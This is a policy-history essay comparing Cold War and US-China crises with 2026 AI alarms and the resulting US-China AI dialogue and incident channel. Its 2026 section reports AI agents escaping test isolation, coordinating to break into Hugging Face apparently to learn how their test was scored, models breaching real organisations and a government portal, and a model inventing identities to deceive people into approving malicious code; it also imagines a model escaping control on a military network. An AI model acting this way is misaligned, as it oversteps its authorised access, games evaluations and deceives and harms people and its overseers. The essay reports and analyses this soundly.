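### Sputnik and the missile gap

Americans quickly came to see Sputnik more as a military matter than a scientific achievement, according to Microsoft's *The Beep Heard Around the World*, a company history blog. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead across an ocean. A month after Sputnik, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. Eisenhower had called in his defence officials and scientists almost immediately after the first launch. They worried less about a great Soviet scientific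 advance than about growing competition in high technology, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives.

The government reorganised for that competition within a year. According to Scientific American, it created a military research agency (now DARPA) in February 1958, passed a law in September to train more scientists and engineers, and opened NASA on 1 October. Eisenhower also accelerated missile development and defence spending.

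The fear was largely mistaken, since the United States was not appreciably behind in missiles. When Eisenhower played down the launch, his critics took it as complacency, and by April 1958 his popularity was at the lowest point of his presidency. A secret panel warned of a mortal threat starting in 1959 or 1960, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, but the American build-up continued.

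Eisenhower did try to use the shock to negotiate restraint. In January 1958 he proposed to the Soviet premier that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles there. Moscow answered in March that it would agree if the United States also gave up its foreign bases. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from those bases. Moscow had no bases near the United States, and long-range rockets were the obvious way to make up for that.

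Sputnik shows why a rival's sudden display of new capability, in particular, may not lead to agreement. The launch frightened Americans, but it also convinced them that the technology was worth having, and they could build their own without anyone's consent. A government that learns of a rival's alarming AI model can likewise try to build its own.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. An honest account of the accident would have revealed that the country was breaking the treaty, so Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

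After British and West German newspapers reported a catastrophe, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city, according to the National Security Archive. The United States made its accusation in March 1980, less than three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some allies and independent American experts said the evidence was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Their doubts were reasonable, because a government might also send trucks and close roads during a natural outbreak. The convention had no inspectors who could settle the question, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

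The Soviet denial that the military had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak lasted through four leaders. In April 1988 a US intelligence officer, Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, told his superiors about a public meeting on the outbreak at the National Academy of Sciences, which was to be repeated at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Meanwhile, according to internal documents that Hoffman (2010) made public, the Soviet leadership was debating how to keep its whole germ-weapons programme hidden despite American and British protests. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then provided scientific proof by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, that livestock had died further along the same line, and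 that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

After the accident, the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and expanded it. Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their most secure laboratories and about unusual outbreaks, but this agreement was not legally binding. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have required inspections. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch violators and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk. The convention still has no verification system.

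The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is the case most like an accident in a secret AI laboratory. It killed people inside one Soviet city and left outsiders little evidence to find, whereas Chernobyl's radiation crossed borders within days and largely forced the Soviet government to explain it. A model that escaped control on a closed military network might leave just as little evidence.

### A collision and a balloon

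On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and landed at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the dispute.

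China announced the collision after about 13 hours and said that the EP-3 had "suddenly turned" into the fighter. The American commander in the Pacific replied that the EP-3 was the size of an airliner, flew at about half the fighter's speed and had kept a straight course. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Chinese pilot had apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew. Chinese officials never accepted this. CPTV (2026), a Connecticut broadcaster, observed that the two countries still gave very different accounts on the 25th anniversary.

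The United States and China had signed agreements on military consultation and a hotline three years earlier, but Washington did not get a quick answer through either. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American diplomat recalled that officials needed direct contact to learn how the crew were, and that CNN was leading with the story by midnight in Washington, about four hours after the collision. The deputy secretary of state later said China had at first failed to respond to high-level attempts to reach it. The Pentagon suggested discussing the collision under the 1998 consultation agreement, which was meant to help the two militaries avoid such incidents, but China declined. It also ruled out a meeting between the militaries and put its foreign ministry in charge.

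Ordinary diplomacy ended the standoff. The turning point was probably a letter from the secretary of state, Colin Powell, to a Chinese vice premier. Officials then exchanged drafts of a second letter for the American ambassador to sign. In it the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance, but it did not give the formal apology Beijing had demanded. American reconnaissance flights resumed on 7 May. China refused to let the EP-3 fly home, so technicians cut it up and a Russian cargo plane carried out the pieces. The two governments did not agree on rules for such encounters until 2014, and they added the main rules for aircraft in 2015.

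China refused contact again in 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. CNN (2023) reported that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. A Chinese military spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said the American use of force had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a call. American officials called the craft a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course and expressed regret. The Pentagon said in June that the balloon had not collected information while it was over the country. Regular military talks, which China had cut back in 2022 over a dispute about Taiwan, resumed only after the two presidents met in November 2023.

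In both cases the two governments had a way to talk, but China chose not to use it when Washington asked. American officials tend to think a crisis line is most useful when relations are at their worst, while Chinese officials treated a conversation as something the other side had to earn. China also risked little by refusing. In 2001 it already held the crew and the plane, and in 2023 the balloon was in the sea before Austin asked for the call, so neither government needed the other's help to prevent further harm. An AI system that was still spreading through both countries' networks would give them a stronger reason to talk.

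### SARS and COVID-19

Between late 2002 and the summer of 2003, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. It started in southern China, where officials hid its extent for months. In April 2003 a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the health ministry admitted. Later that month the government removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

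In May 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations. The old regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new ones a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm reports from doctors or newspapers. Both the United States and China accepted these rules, which belong to the third level of coordination. Member states had asked for a revision in 1995, so SARS sped up work they had already begun.

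COVID-19 began to test the regulations at the end of 2019. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January 2020. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". A joint study by the WHO and China in early 2021 did not settle where the virus came from, and China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase.

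The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. China supported it, but the United States took no part because Trump had ordered it to leave the WHO that January. The agreement left the most contentious subject, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that negotiators had to finish before any state could sign.

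COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and SARS killed none, yet COVID-19 did more to divide Washington and Beijing. Bigger shocks therefore do not always bring more cooperation. The larger death toll may be part of the reason, because it gave each government more to answer for. But SARS also differed in other ways: it disappeared within months, nobody seriously accused China of having made it, and a new Chinese leadership could blame officials it had inherited. The two governments also got on fairly well in 2003, whereas COVID-19 arrived during a trade war and an American election year. Two outbreaks are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

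### Cause, liability and blame

In most of these disputes, the government with the best evidence also had the most to lose from sharing it. Soviet officials controlled access to Sverdlovsk, and Chinese officials controlled access to Wuhan. The rival then has to rely on satellite images, leaks and inference, which are easy to dismiss. The government itself may not know the truth. Some analysts suspected that the Chinese military had given civilian leaders false information about the 2001 collision to hide its mistakes. An AI company could similarly mislead its government about why a model had failed.

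Admitting the cause of an accident may also mean admitting that somebody ignored a warning. In December 2000, the United States formally protested dangerous Chinese interceptions. A video from January 2001 shows the same fighter that later hit the EP-3 flying about 20 feet from an American plane. One explanation for Beijing's hard line is that its leaders knew this history and feared an American backlash, so they accused the United States first.

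Fear of liability can make even small sums important. China billed the United States about $1 million for costs that included holding the crew. One member of Congress introduced a bill to forbid payment until China had reimbursed American costs. The Pentagon sent a "non-negotiable" $34,567, which China rejected. Neither government needed the money, but the amount suggested who was at fault. In 2025 an American court ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion over COVID-19, in a case that China did not defend. A government that expects claims this large has reason to withhold the records that investigators would need after an accident.

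Blaming a rival can also help a leader politically at home. Kennedy gained from the missile gap, and both Washington and Beijing had failures to explain in 2020. An accusation benefits a leader at once, while an agreement takes years to bring benefits, which the rival shares. Once the public believes the accusation, the leader may find it hard to negotiate with that rival. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts thought growing nationalism had limited Chinese leaders' choices in 2001.

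### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss should cause much less of this trouble because nobody has died, so there is less to compensate and less to gain from blame. But people often take a near miss as a sign that they are safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

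In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had students run a simulated rover, with estimates of wheel damage on screen and payoffs that depended on their performance. In one experiment, every participant saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think the statistical probability of failure had fallen.

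As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineer thinks her system has either a 10% or a 1% chance of disaster each year, and finds both equally likely. Her estimate is then 5.5%. After a year with no disaster and no other information, she should lower it slightly, to 5.3%. But if the year included a near miss, and near misses are ten times as common in the more dangerous kind of system, she should raise it to about 9.2%, so recording the year as a success would move her estimate in the wrong direction.

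A near miss can make people less cautious when it causes no visible damage. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants considered a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing or had read about a near miss with some obvious harm. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their appetite for risk. PreventionWeb describes Dillon's work as distinguishing near misses that make a system look resilient from those that make it look vulnerable. Officials might therefore learn more from an AI accident that destroyed one warehouse than from a false alarm that a duty officer cancelled in time.

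This evidence concerns individuals, many of them students. The hurricane experiments, including an earlier one in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), also used hypothetical storms. Governments might do better because they have specialists whose job is to study close calls, but the nuclear record is not very encouraging. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) collected cases in *Too Close for Comfort* in which states came near to using nuclear weapons, and observed that people, especially in nuclear-armed countries, commonly regard the decades since 1945 as a success.

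In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s, so the incident could not have created pressure for an agreement during the Cold War.

### The cases together

The table lists the shocks from these Cold War and US–China disputes, including those that led to agreement. The level is the highest the two rivals reached together after the event, whether or not the event caused it.

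| Event | What followed, and after how long | Level | Effect on the underlying competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 9 years 5 months | 4 | Testing moved underground |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Test-ban talks, almost 13 months | 1 | Faster missile and space programmes |
| U-2 shot down, May 1960 | No agreement | None | Test-ban talks stalled |
| Berlin confrontation, 1961 | No agreement | None | Nuclear testing resumed |
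| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, just under 8 months; test ban, about 9 months | 4 | Missile building continued |
| Collisions at sea, 1960s | Incidents at Sea Agreement, over 4 years from the first US proposal | 4 | Safer encounters, no limit on fleets |
| Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | Non-binding declarations, 7 years | 3, weakly | Soviet programme expanded |
| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | No agreement; secret until the 1990s | None | None visible |
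| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, 5 months | 3 | No limit on nuclear weapons |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Rules for air and sea encounters, over 13 years | 4 | Surveillance flights resumed |
| SARS, 2002–03 | International Health Regulations, about 2 years | 3 | Little rivalry at stake |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | Pandemic agreement without the United States, over 5 years | None | Relations worsened |
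| Balloon, February 2023 | Military talks resumed, 9 months | 1 | No limit on surveillance |

In the full list of cases, only Cuba and Chernobyl led to a new signed agreement between the rivals within a year. Someone arguing that shocks produce agreement could cite just Cuba, the collisions at sea, Chernobyl and SARS, and count all four as successes. That selection leaves out the failures, which Dimitrov and colleagues wanted researchers to study. Without them, a policymaker cannot tell how often a shock leads to an agreement.

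Chance alone would make many disasters appear to have led to agreements. Suppose alarming events happen to two rivals at random, once every two years on average, and have no effect on diplomacy. The probability that at least one of them falls in the two years before any given treaty is still 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. Cold War shocks were at least this frequent for long periods, so a historian could find a crisis before most treaties even if none of the crises had mattered.

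The longer list has a similar problem. It contains only events that people remember and have documented, and the 1983 false alarm is on it only because former Soviet officers eventually talked. Including near misses that stayed secret would probably lower the success rate further. The events also influenced one another, since the Soviet naval build-up that led to the collisions was a response to the Cuban missile crisis. For these reasons, two out of thirteen should not be read as the odds that an AI incident would lead to agreement.

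The delay between a disaster and an agreement also depends on which event one counts from. The table lists the Partial Test Ban Treaty twice, nine years after Castle Bravo and nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and one cannot tell from it how much each event contributed to the treaty.

The table does show that a severe shock is not enough to produce agreement, since COVID-19 did not, and that a shock does not always prevent one. None of the thirteen cases led directly to verified limits on development. The nearest equivalent to such limits was the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which each side could check by satellite and which came when relations were improving. To estimate how much an incident raises the chance of agreement, a researcher would also have to count agreements reached in relatively quiet periods, like this one.

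## What did the AI alarms of 2026 change between Washington and Beijing?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first understanding on AI between American and Chinese presidents, agreeing on human control of nuclear weapons. No AI accident had prompted it. The alarms came in 2026, first over an Anthropic model that the company would not release to the public, and then over AI agents that broke into the systems of outside organisations. By late September, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Officials were already discussing such a channel before any of the break-ins became public, so the break-ins may not explain the agreement.

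### Talks before the alarms

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, where the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced that the countries needed an emergency line for AI, and that they had authorised talks for 2024.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a writer who has taken part in unofficial US-China exchanges, reports that the US side focused on misuse of AI, explicitly including misuse by China. Some Americans complained afterwards that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general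 policy officials. A few months later, Washington gathered a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less worried than the Americans about losing control of AI, because they expected to use it mainly in factories and services.

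Even so, the two presidents reached their nuclear understanding in Peru six months after Geneva. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes a narrower agreement, that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The narrower version would still let an army use AI to analyse radar data or draft options for a commander.

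Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it not particularly interested. For most of the next year, according to Geopolitechs, the two governments' dealings on AI were about chips and computing power. By then, an emergency line for AI was the kind of proposal Kingdon describes. Specialists and even presidents had considered it, and it lacked only political will.

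### The alarms

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Most of the flaws it had found had not been fixed. Anthropic reportedly limited access to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. Singapore's cyber security agency asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences. This was a capability shock, since the model had not yet done any known harm.

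The break-ins of the following months were warning shots. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

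On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions two more cases. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model in a British security test had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

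The victims in these accounts are companies, the operators of infected systems, an Australian public service and people whom a model deceived. The accounts mention no deaths. Every model involved was American and no Chinese victims are mentioned, so Beijing had less reason than Washington to treat the break-ins as its own problem. The Los Angeles Times expected China to argue in any talks that American companies were pushing the world towards the danger, and Beijing could take the break-ins as support for that argument.

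### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Trump and Xi had planned their Beijing summit long before Mythos. Trump announced the visit after the two met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. They had just agreed to a truce in their trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chip companies.

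The visit was due in the first week of April 2026, but the war with Iran delayed it until 13 May. If it had gone ahead on time, the presidents would probably have met before the new AI model Mythos had caused much alarm. Instead, Mythos was in the news for several weeks while officials could still change the summit agenda.

On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on that agenda, including cooperation on AI safety and threats from non-state groups. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 7 May who would lead its side, a spokesperson had "no information available at this time". Geopolitechs calls this exchange the first clear return of AI safety to the two countries' public agenda since Geneva. On 10 May a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China on other sensitive matters, though its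 form was "yet to be determined". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions.

Geopolitechs gives several reasons why Washington would want China involved despite the American lead. If the United States made its companies submit their most capable models for review before release, American releases would slow down and Chinese companies would catch up, unless Beijing imposed something similar. If Washington kept such models away from criminals and terrorists but Beijing did not, those groups could get the same capability from China. The United States might also want mutual limits on using AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons research.

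The American lead was also short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind Mythos, and an American government institute had recently put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best American ones. By Amodei's estimate, a Chinese company would have a comparable model between October 2026 and April 2027, so if the US government wanted safeguards on both sides, it had little time to arrange them.

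In China, the alarm may instead have been about falling behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some heads of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. Someone with that doubt might want rules to hold the leader back, or more money and chips to close the gap.

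Washington was also divided. In the same month that the Treasury put AI on the agenda, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. Just before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

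The summit produced little on AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026) judged that both governments had put the fragile economic truce first and had changed nothing structural in the relationship. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, but claimed only that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The two governments did not announce an agreed channel until September.

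### The September agreement

Trade officials handled much of the diplomacy on AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the American trade representative met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end of a report on tariffs and trade. American accounts give it more attention. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel that weekend. *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart, adds that in earlier talks the two sides had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

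Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that there was still no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its list of results, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the American wording, which ChinaTechNews reproduces, with Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

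| Point | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

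The two statements are so similar that the two sides must have negotiated them together, and they differ mostly in terminology. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry, in a reply quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using its own. Both statements refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted an earlier conversation, perhaps the one in New York, as the first.

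The difference over timing could matter more. The American text allowed for a meeting in October, but the Chinese text specified November, when Xi would be hosting Trump at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

The 2026 texts each give the AI channel one sentence, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The 1963 hotline memorandum reserved its line for emergencies without defining them, but it specified the route, a backup and each government's duties.

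AI was also a small part of the visit. China's list of eight results includes a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The presidents extended the trade truce by two months. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

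Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than be on guard, the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported. That remark was probably aimed at American chip controls as much as at safety. Two and a half years earlier, the Chinese side had considered American fears academic. Xi's emphasis on control is therefore a real change of tone, though it is also an easy position for the country that is behind.

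### Speech, chips and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Sharing testing methods would go further than the September texts, in which the two sides promised only to exchange views. But he warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

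Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The United States already restricted direct sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The new rules were meant to stop this. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after a new chip restriction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a brief hug and a Chinese account of the meeting that called for greater coordination on AI safety without mentioning the chip restrictions. Chinese delegates had used an AI safety meeting in Geneva to complain about export controls, but in Shenzhen Beijing kept the two subjects apart in public. After the balloon incident of 2023, China had refused even a telephone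 call. The Shenzhen meeting is some evidence that AI talks could survive a dispute, though the dispute was only days old and both presidents wanted a friendly summit.

The most surprising result was a reported agreement on military AI that was not in any document. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

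Requiring a human to approve an operation is different from requiring a commander to confirm each strike. Suppose a general approves an operation in the morning and a swarm of drones then selects its own targets for six hours. A human approved the operation, but nobody was involved in the decisions that killed people. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough.

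The Chinese version is vaguer still. Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it.

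Bessent's description might therefore be accurate, or it might overstate a general remark by Xi. Trump partly supported it when he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Seven weeks earlier the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

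Treasury Secretary Bessent, who runs the AI talks, told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He may have had criminals and spies in mind, since American officials had reported attacks that used Chinese models. But American models carried out the best-documented AI break-ins of the year. If Bessent routinely attributes such attacks to China, the two governments could struggle to agree on the cause of the next one.

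### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the AI dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. Reports on Shenzhen by Reuters, VOA and The Straits Times describe no separate session of AI officials, though one could have taken place unannounced.

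The incident channel was still a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes noted that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a mechanism for notifying each other, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. There is no public sign that either government has used or tested the channel.

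Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### Did the alarms cause the agreements?

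The first evidence that alarm over the Mythos model prompted the talks about a channel is that officials said so to the Los Angeles Times at the time. But the officials were anonymous and had a reason to present a reversal of policy as a response to new facts.

The timing is stronger evidence that Mythos made a difference. In the autumn of 2025, a truce was in place and the two presidents met, yet AI safety did not return to the public agenda. By late April 2026, the truce was still in force, another summit was approaching, and AI safety was on the agenda. Mythos is the most obvious difference between the two periods. The topics also fit this explanation, because the Treasury official spoke of threats from non-state groups, and a criminal group would want a model that finds security flaws.

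But the two dates differed in other ways. Chinese models had been catching up, which by itself gave Washington a reason to talk. At Busan the leaders had to settle a trade war, while the later summits had room for other subjects. Leaders who meet several times in a year also need something to announce. An incident channel is easy to set up, sounds responsible and was already familiar to officials in both capitals, so the leaders might eventually have announced one anyway.

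The probability that the alarm led to the talks depends heavily on how likely they were without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the two governments reopening AI safety talks by May was 80% with Mythos and 20% without it. If the alarm could only help, the probability that it made the difference, given that the talks did reopen, is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. If the chance without Mythos was instead 60%, that probability falls to 25%. The long American indifference before April suggests that the chance without Mythos was low, so the alarm probably did hasten the talks.

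The AI talks also depended on the truce, which supplied the meetings and even the negotiators, since Bessent and He Lifeng handled AI alongside tariffs. Without those meetings, officials alarmed by Mythos would have had to set up a new forum with a government they distrusted. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks would lose their forum. Levy and colleagues found that when East-West relations worsened after 1979, talks that had not yet led to firm rules suffered most.

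The talks about a channel came before the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have started the process, though they might have helped to finish it. In May, Mehta saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks, and by September the White House was announcing a dialogue. The attack on Hugging Face came in between, as did Anthropic's disclosures and then a wave of public warnings from people inside the industry. The final agreement came 74 days after the attack ended.

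But a senior official had already said in May that the White House wanted a channel, and four months is an ordinary time for officials to agree on wording that both governments can publish. The published passages on AI do not mention the attack or any other incident. Trump was dismissing fears about AI in the same month he agreed to the channel, so if the break-ins had an effect, it was probably on officials such as Bessent. The break-ins may have made a modest agreement easier to defend, but there is no direct evidence that they changed its date or content.

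The November understanding is even harder to connect to an alarm. It extends an idea that Biden and Xi had endorsed for nuclear weapons in 2024, and none of the known incidents in 2026 involved a military system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios for how AI errors might start or prolong a war. He expected people to keep dying from mistakes until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider.

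Mythos is therefore the strongest candidate for a catalyst in 2026, but it does not fit the expectation that a disaster would bring the two countries together, because it had not hurt anybody when the talks resumed. The break-ins did cause harm, but by then the talks were already under way. The capability shock was also a more effective catalyst than Sputnik, perhaps because the model that frightened Washington had been built by an American company. Americans could respond to the Soviet satellite in 1957 by launching their own, but in 2026 the United States already had the model, and officials worried about who would have it next.

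### How far the two governments went

Measured against the five levels of coordination, the position at the end of November was as follows.

| Level | What the two governments had done |
|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Agreed on a dialogue and discussed AI at ministerial and presidential level |
| 2. Incident channel | Agreed to establish one, without publishing how it would work |
| 3. Duties to notify | Nothing binding; Bessent spoke of alerts, but the September texts require none |
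| 4. Shared rules of conduct | The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and Bessent's unwritten one on military operations |
| 5. Verified limits on development | Nothing |

The governments had thus reached the first level and agreed to the second. The two understandings at the fourth level are weaker than they look, because neither comes with a way to check it and the later one has no agreed text. The clearer of the two, on nuclear weapons, came before the alarms.

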